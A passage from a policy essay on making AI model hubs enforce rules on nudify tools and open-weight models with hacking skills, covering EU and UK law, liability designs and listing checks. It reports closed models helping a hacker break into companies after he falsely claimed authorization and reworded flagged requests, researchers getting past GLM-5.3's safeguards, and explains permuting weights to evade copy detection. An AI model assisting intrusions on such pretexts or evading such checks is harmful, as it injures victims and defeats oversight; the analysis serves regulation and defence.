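Gorwa and Veale argue that extending this idea to hubs would cause a "head-on collision" with the law on hosts. A distributor must check products in advance, but the law on hosts protects a company that doesn't know what its users have uploaded and forbids any general duty to monitor uploads. The same conflict arises outside AI, because much of what users upload to an online marketplace is an offer to sell a product.

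Gorwa and Veale were writing about the proposed Act. The final version avoids most of the conflict because it places few duties on distributors, and those duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The ban on nudify systems applies to placing a system on the market, which means making it available there for the first time. The builder of the Space does that, so classifying Hugging Face as a distributor would not be enough to make it liable for the Space.

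Authorities can still order the hub to act. Gorwa and Veale point to the EU's market surveillance rules, which exist to get dangerous products off sale and let authorities order takedowns and require online services to cooperate. An authority would normally first tell the builder to fix or withdraw the Space. If the builder is anonymous or ignores it, and nothing else would remove a serious risk, the authority can order the page's removal or a warning to users. If that fails, it can require online services to restrict access.

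This power is much stronger than Kamp's notice about DeepSeek, because a platform that disagrees with an order can't ignore it and would have to challenge it in court. But an order applies to a system the authority has already found, so a copy under another name would need another investigation unless the hub looked for copies itself.

### Britain's rules on tools and images

British law has separate rules for the person who makes an image, the service that carries it and the supplier of the tool. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence covers private users, whom the EU ban leaves out. Shultz and colleagues report that the UK has also recently enacted a 48-hour deadline for services to remove such images.

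Ministers promised a ban on nudify tools in December 2025. During the dispute over Grok the following month, they said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to make supplying such tools an offence. The bill already contained a similar offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. As introduced, that offence applied to anyone who made, possessed or supplied a tool "made or adapted" for that purpose. It carried up to five years in prison and protected hosts that didn't know what they were storing.

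The "made or adapted" test is narrower than the EU's. It covers a model that someone has tuned to produce abuse images, but not a general image editor that produces them because nobody added a filter. In January, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, asked whether a ban on nudify apps would cover a tool with many uses, such as Grok. The EU's second test does cover general chatbots, which can breach it if they lack adequate safeguards.

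The regulator Ofcom can also act against nudify services under the Online Safety Act of 2023. In November 2025 it fined the operator of one nudify site £50,000 for not checking visitors' ages. The fine didn't address most of the harm, which came from the site's main function of digitally undressing people. App stores do not yet have comparable duties under the Act. Ofcom must first report on how children use them, and ministers can then decide whether to extend the rules.

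### Knowledge, strict liability and reasonable procedures

If legislators make model hubs liable only for violations they know about, a hub can reduce its legal risk by not looking for them. Under the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it searches voluntarily, but anything it finds counts as knowledge. A hub that tested 1,000 Spaces and found 300 violations would have to deal with all 300 quickly, while a hub that tested nothing could wait for complaints.

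Strict liability removes this advantage, but it could also end open uploading. Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year comes to $50 for each of its three million models. If one model in a thousand led to a $100,000 penalty, the average cost would be $100 per model, twice the hub's revenue per model. The hub would have to charge uploaders or accept models only from companies it knew. That might be justified for models that could help cause a disaster, but it would be excessive for the whole hub.

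Shultz and colleagues propose a middle option they call "failure to prevent" liability, based on British law. Under the UK's Bribery Act of 2010, a company is guilty if someone working on its behalf pays a bribe for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A hub would similarly be liable for violations unless it could show it had taken reasonable precautions.

The comparison with employers isn't exact, because uploaders don't work for the hub and it has much less control over them than an employer has over its staff. The proposal still gives the hub a reason to search. A fair law would have to specify the precautions in advance. For example, it could require a hub to test its most-used image editors every month and switch off any that failed until the developer added a working filter.

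A hub that tests its Spaces could have a safe harbour, which would protect it from penalties for violations the tests missed. The protection should end for any Space that the hub knows is in violation and leaves running. It should also depend on tests that an outside auditor can repeat, or hubs will choose easy ones. Testing for child sexual abuse material needs separate legal permission, because a test that detects the violation does so by producing an illegal image. The European Union's text allows such testing where national law does.

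### Size thresholds

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties only to platforms above a threshold of 45 million users, which makes sense for social networks, where harm grows with the audience. Gorwa and Veale point out that models affect people indirectly, through a much smaller number of developers. One developer can download a model, put it in an app and reach a million people, but the hub will count only one user. Shultz and colleagues add that most of the harm they study comes from small sites, often outside the EU, to which the strictest duties don't apply.

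Removing the threshold would burden a university that shares a few dozen models. A law could instead base the duty on what a hub does. Any service that runs image editors for the public would have to test them, whatever its size, while a site that only stores files would have lighter duties. At the rate assumed earlier for Hugging Face, testing 1,000 image editors would cost about $33 in computing time. Staff would cost more, but a service that can afford to run the editors can probably afford to test them.

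This would not help with a foreign site that ignores European law. For such sites, Shultz and colleagues recommend duties for payment companies, web hosts and the registrars that sell internet addresses. Search engines would also have to drop every result from a site once authorities had seized its address. These measures could reach sites that no app store controls, though the itch.io case shows how much lawful material can be removed when a payment company acts on a vague standard.

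### Making wrongful removal cost something

Platforms remove too much when the law punishes only removing too little. Let *q* be the chance that a complaint is right, *F* the penalty for ignoring a valid complaint, and *G* the cost to the platform of removing something lawful. A platform that considers only these costs will remove the item when:

*q* > *G* / (*F* + *G*)

If *F* is $50,000 and *G* is zero, the platform will remove the item however weak the complaint. If *G* is $5,000, it will remove the item when the complaint has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right. If *G* is also $50,000, that threshold rises to 50 per cent.

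The right threshold for removal depends on the item. It should be low for an intimate picture, because removing one by mistake usually does little harm, while leaving one up by mistake can do a lot. The Take It Down Act sets it close to zero. It protects platforms that remove lawful pictures in good faith and gives the people who posted them no formal way to object. Applying the same rule to models would be a mistake, because one false complaint could take down an image editor that thousands of developers use.

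The Digital Services Act discourages wrongful removals by requiring platforms to give reasons and allow appeals, and a regulator can fine a platform that neglects these duties. A law for model hubs could go further and let the regulator fine a hub that repeatedly removes models without evidence. It should also let developers recover their losses from people who knowingly send false complaints, as the Swarthmore students did from Diebold.

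## Using model hubs to enforce safety requirements for advanced AI

The Take It Down Act and the European ban on nudify systems deal with harm done by many users, but one skilled group could do serious damage with a more capable model. This became a practical problem for hacking in 2026, when Chinese developers published the weights of models that could write working attacks on real software. The developers took some precautions before publishing, but there is no public sign that any hub required them to.

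### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. The most skilled have always been closed models, whose developers keep the weights and let customers use the models only through servers the developers control. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

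AISI gave each model 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also asked models to carry out a whole attack, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. On this test, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show how a model would do against an alert security team.

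The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result, judging GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be about equal to those of a closed model from February. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on the same simulated network. They reported that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The Decoder considers this consistent with AISI's earlier estimate.

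The best evidence on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, comes from Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a closed model, in April and offered it only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, so on this measure the gap between the two models was less than five months.

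GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. KrASIA reports Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

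Defenders can use the gap to fix flaws before criminals get similar tools. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. If every hub held back new open-weight models for two weeks, a gap of 4 to 7 months would grow by about 7 to 12 per cent, a modest gain at a useful time.

### What Z.ai and Moonshot did before release

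On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai admitted it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were released. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety.

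Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But a developer can screen and monitor only use on servers it controls, so a downloaded copy keeps only the training. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's own protected models.

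Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people consider open ones dangerous. However, the government testers, who have no such interest, also found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not prevent work on exploits.

Two weeks was also too short for most outside testers to publish anything. The table's dates for Kimi K3 come from Forkast. The date of the Japanese test comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), which reports that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

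| Model | Weights public | Outside assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | CAISI, finished 8 July | 22 days after release |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | AISI and CAISI, 23 July (preliminary) | 4 days before release |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | CAISI, 17 September | About 3 weeks after |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Anthropic, 29 September | About a month after |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | About 2 months after |

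Some testers may have known their results well before publishing them, and Z.ai's partners had the model before everyone else. The Kimi K3 case shows that government institutes can finish a preliminary test before a model's weights are released. It also shows that a test achieves little when nobody has agreed what result would stop a release. The institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not kept it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights four days later.

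Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with the material. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version was still far better than K3, which had solved 33.3 per cent.

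Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 per cent. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. To check the effect of the removal, outsiders would also need Moonshot's own test and the unreleased version that scored 90.5 per cent.

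Somebody with enough hacking examples and computing power could probably train part of the missing skill back into the model. That is more work than switching off refusals, so Moonshot's method should protect better than Z.ai's. A hub receives the model after training, so it could not have done the same, but it can refuse to list a model until the developer has taken such precautions.

### Seven possible listing requirements

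A hub with three million models can't examine every upload closely. Because violations are rare, trying to do so would overwhelm its staff with false alarms. It could apply the stricter requirements only to new base models above a certain size and use simpler checks for their variants.

| Requirement | What it proves | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader's identity | Who is answerable for the page | Uploader | A borrowed name, or a well-known company with a dangerous model |
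| Safety documents | The developer has described its tests and safeguards | Developer | The claims are wrong, or apply only to the developer's own servers |
| Signed result from an outside tester | A named tester examined exactly these files | Developer or government | A lenient tester, a missing test or no pass mark |
| Waiting period | Nothing by itself, but others get time to test and fix flaws | Developer and users, in lost time | It ends before the tests do, or the developer publishes elsewhere |
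| Gated access | Each recipient gave details or won approval | Developer or hub, in staff time | One recipient passes on a copy |
| Match against withdrawn models | The file is not identical to a banned one | Hub, very little | Any change to the file |
| Hub's own dangerous-capability tests | What the model did in the tests | Hub | Skills the tests didn't reveal, or too few experts to judge the answers |

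Identity checks would have made no difference to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, whose developers published under their own names. The checks would be more useful for variants, because a hub could use them to stop a banned uploader from returning under another name. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) welcomes Google's similar check on Android developers.

A hub can check safety documents with little effort if it only looks for missing sections. It should ask developers which safeguards remain after someone downloads the files. GLM-5.3's developer could truthfully have listed only refusal training.

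A signed result is stronger evidence. The tester calculates a digital fingerprint of the model's files, records it in a report with the name, date and result of each test, and signs the report with a private cryptographic key. When the developer uploads the model, the hub recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the tester's public key. If the fingerprints match and the signature is valid, the hub can confirm, without running the model, that this tester examined these exact files.

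The hub still has to decide which results are acceptable. It could require that a new model be no more dangerous than the best open-weight model already available, which is roughly the standard Moonshot set itself. This rule would prevent sudden jumps in danger if the hub enforced it exactly. If the hub instead allowed each new model to be 10 per cent more capable than the last, the limit would more than double after eight releases. A fixed limit would not rise, but it might soon exclude most of the models that defenders want.

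Gated access becomes less secure as the number of recipients grows. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of leaking the model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent with 20 recipients and 87 per cent with 200. Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan about a week later. Gating is therefore reasonable for a short test with a few partners, but it is a poor way to keep a popular model from criminals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. The American companies can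 enforce this requirement because the models stay on servers they control.

The computing for a hub's own tests need not be expensive. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost $460. Testing all 6,500 models without safeguards found on Hugging Face this way would cost about $3 million if they were all as expensive to run. Those tests would also reveal little, since removing a model's refusals does not add hacking skills. The hub would do better to test the base models and spend the money saved on experts.

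Biology is harder to test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive questions than American models did, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes specialists, and a detailed public test could itself be dangerous. Government institutes are better suited to this testing than a hub's moderators.

### Why an exact match misses altered copies

SHA-256, a common method of calculating fingerprints, produces a 256-bit string. If someone changes a single bit in a model's files, about half the bits in the fingerprint change, so two almost identical models have fingerprints as different as those of two unrelated models.

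Most people who alter a model are compressing it to fit on a smaller computer, not trying to hide it. Compression rounds the model's weights. If the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.1372 becomes 0.15, and nearly every other number in the file changes as well. The compressed model gives similar answers but has an entirely different fingerprint. Converting a file from Safetensors to GGUF changes the fingerprint even if every weight stays the same.

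A hub could instead compare the weights themselves. Light retraining usually moves them only slightly, so it could take a million numbers from the same positions in two models and measure how closely they agree. That should find most ordinary variants, including compressed ones. Someone who wants to evade the check can rearrange the model. Take two neighbouring matrices, W₁ and W₂, with a simple function σ that acts on each number separately:

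y = W₂σ(W₁x)

Let P be a matrix that changes the order of the rows in W₁. If the uploader also rearranges the columns of W₂ to match, the result is the same:

(W₂P⁻¹)σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The model behaves exactly as before, but the numbers are in different positions, so the comparison shows little resemblance. A better program could compare properties that don't depend on the order, but a determined uploader could then try to disguise those.

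Comparing weights would not catch a new model trained on a withdrawn model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable. If the accusation is right, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, gained some of Fable's abilities without any transfer of weights.

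### One release from upload to withdrawal

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model called Heron, which has passed an outside test of its hacking skills. The table shows what happens to it over 16 days.

| Day | What happens | What the hub can still do | Control lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company uploads Heron, and 3,000 people download it. | Block further downloads | **Over the 3,000 copies** |
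| 1 | A hub in another country copies the files. | Block downloads from its own site | **Over supply**: people can get Heron elsewhere |
| 4 | Users upload compressed versions and one that no longer refuses requests. | Remove the variants it can identify | **Over the safeguards** |
| 10 | A university finds that Heron gives expert help with making a dangerous virus. | Block Heron within the hour, pending a decision | Nothing new |
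| 14 | A regulator orders Heron's withdrawal. | Remove the official page, 30 exact copies, 90 variants that name Heron as their base and 20 more that it finds by comparing weights | **Over 10 disguised variants** that it misses |
| 16 | The foreign hub keeps its copy, because the order has no force in its country. | Ask again | Nothing new: the copy was out of reach from day 1 |

The hub loses most of its control in the first four days, before anyone knows about the danger. The signed test was genuine but covered only hacking. Even if the hub responded perfectly on days 10 and 14, anyone who looked for Heron could still get it.

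If the company had instead given Heron to 20 testers, including the university, and withheld the weights for 30 days, the university would have reported the problem before any copy was public. The company could then have retrained Heron or kept it closed. Withholding the weights for two weeks would have left only four days to confirm the finding and decide what to do.

Withdrawing Heron late could still reduce the risk. Suppose it cuts the number of people trying to misuse the model from 100 to 10. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 9.5 to 1 per cent, using the same formula as for leaks. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the overall chance falls only from 99 to 40 per cent. The real benefit would probably be smaller in both cases because, as with Civitai's ban, the people who give up are likely to be the least determined.

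### Kraakman's conditions applied to AI

Kraakman's four conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper give different answers for different AI risks, even when the same hub carries the files.

| Case | Do penalties on wrongdoers fail to deter serious harm? | Are the hub's own incentives too weak? | Can the hub reliably prevent the harm? | Can it detect the problem at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
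| Malicious files | Often: attackers are anonymous or abroad | No: the victims are its users | Mostly: nobody wants a copy that steals their own passwords | Yes, with scanners and some human review |
| NCII tools | Often: many private users | Yes: the victims are usually outsiders | Largely for Spaces, partly for downloads | Yes for image editors, less so for add-ons |
| Cyber-capable weights | Often: many attackers are abroad | Yes: popular models attract users | Only briefly: it can delay the first release | Yes for the skill, no for the user's purpose |
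| Weights that could help make biological weapons | Yes: punishment comes too late | Probably: one hub bears little of the cost of a disaster | Only before the first public copy | Only with specialist testers |
| Closed models that never pass through a hub | Sometimes | Not relevant | No: it has nothing to withhold | No: it never receives the model |

Legal duties on hubs are easiest to justify for tools that create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because hubs lack a strong incentive to act against them but can do a lot. For models that could help someone make biological weapons, the need is greater but hubs have less power. A duty on hubs makes sense there only if it applies before a model is listed and other hubs follow it too. Model weights with cyber capabilities pose an extra difficulty, because the dangerous skills a test detects are also useful.

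Closed models need a gatekeeper other than model hubs. Uren recounts that a hacker whose files the security company OALABS studied broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He got their help by claiming that his targets had authorized the tests. The models flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he reworded those. No hub could have prevented any of this. The developers at least had access to the conversations, but they did a poor job of stopping him.

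### Hubs, developers and computing providers

Gorwa and Veale think hubs could become careful and proportionate points of access for regulators. A regulator could deal with a few hubs instead of thousands of uploaders, and could delay one model without restricting every model of its kind. Hubs can also see which variants people have published and block them quickly. The argument is weaker for large developers, which can publish on their own websites or choose a hub in another country. Z.ai might accept a two-week delay on Hugging Face if it already planned one, but a six-month delay would give it a good reason to leave.

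People who favour open weights object that restrictions take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models: users can run them privately and adapt them, nobody can withdraw them unexpectedly, and researchers can study their weights. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Uren concludes that governments should put their effort into better security, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

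So far, open weights have not caused the disaster that some people feared. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but it is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

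The argument that wider access improves defence is convincing for hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to customers within days. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce and distribute, so wider access may help attackers sooner than it helps defenders.

Developers are best placed to control what a model can do because they choose its training material, can test it before anyone else has a copy, and can decide not to publish the weights. Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro are a good example, but the company made them voluntarily and measured their effect itself. A hub could make such precautions harder to skip by asking for an outside test, even if it lacks the expertise to run one.

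Governments could also enforce safety requirements through the companies that provide computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier. At four bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold them. Few people own that much equipment, and a company that rents it out can check who its customers are. But it normally doesn't inspect the models they run, and doing so would expose a great deal of confidential work.

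This control also gets weaker as developers make smaller models. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, which take up about 160 gigabytes at four bits each and would fit on three such chips. Controls on training have gaps too. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, export controls made Kimi K3 harder to build but did not prevent it. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give the main chip supplier ownership of a major hub, which would make joint checks easier but give Nvidia a reason to resist them.

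### What EU law asks of developers and not of hubs

The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to misuse it), reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk.

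Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though no developer can recall weights that people have downloaded.

These rules don't require a hub to check whether a developer has notified the Commission or carried out any tests. Nor could a hub reliably tell from the files whether a model exceeds the threshold. A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is:

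*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text, and *D* is the number of fragments it was trained on. The hub can determine *N* from the files, but not *D*. A model with an *N* of 50 billion would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion fragments, and the hub would have to rely on the developer's count of them.

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Hubs could require the developer of any listed model to provide a public summary of its tests, and check automatically that the summary exists. Hubs would miss some models, because a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model meets the threshold, and people could copy the weights before the model appears on the list. Hubs could close this gap by asking the developer of every large new model to declare how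 much computation was used to train it before hosting the model.

Modified models are a bigger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who uploads the result therefore has none of these duties, and the original developer can't control what that person does.

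A hub can at least stop distributing the variant. EU law could require hubs to look for variants whenever the Commission orders a model's withdrawal. Hubs would first check the base model listed on each model's page, then compare weights. The law should require only a reasonable search, since even a careful hub will miss some disguised copies.
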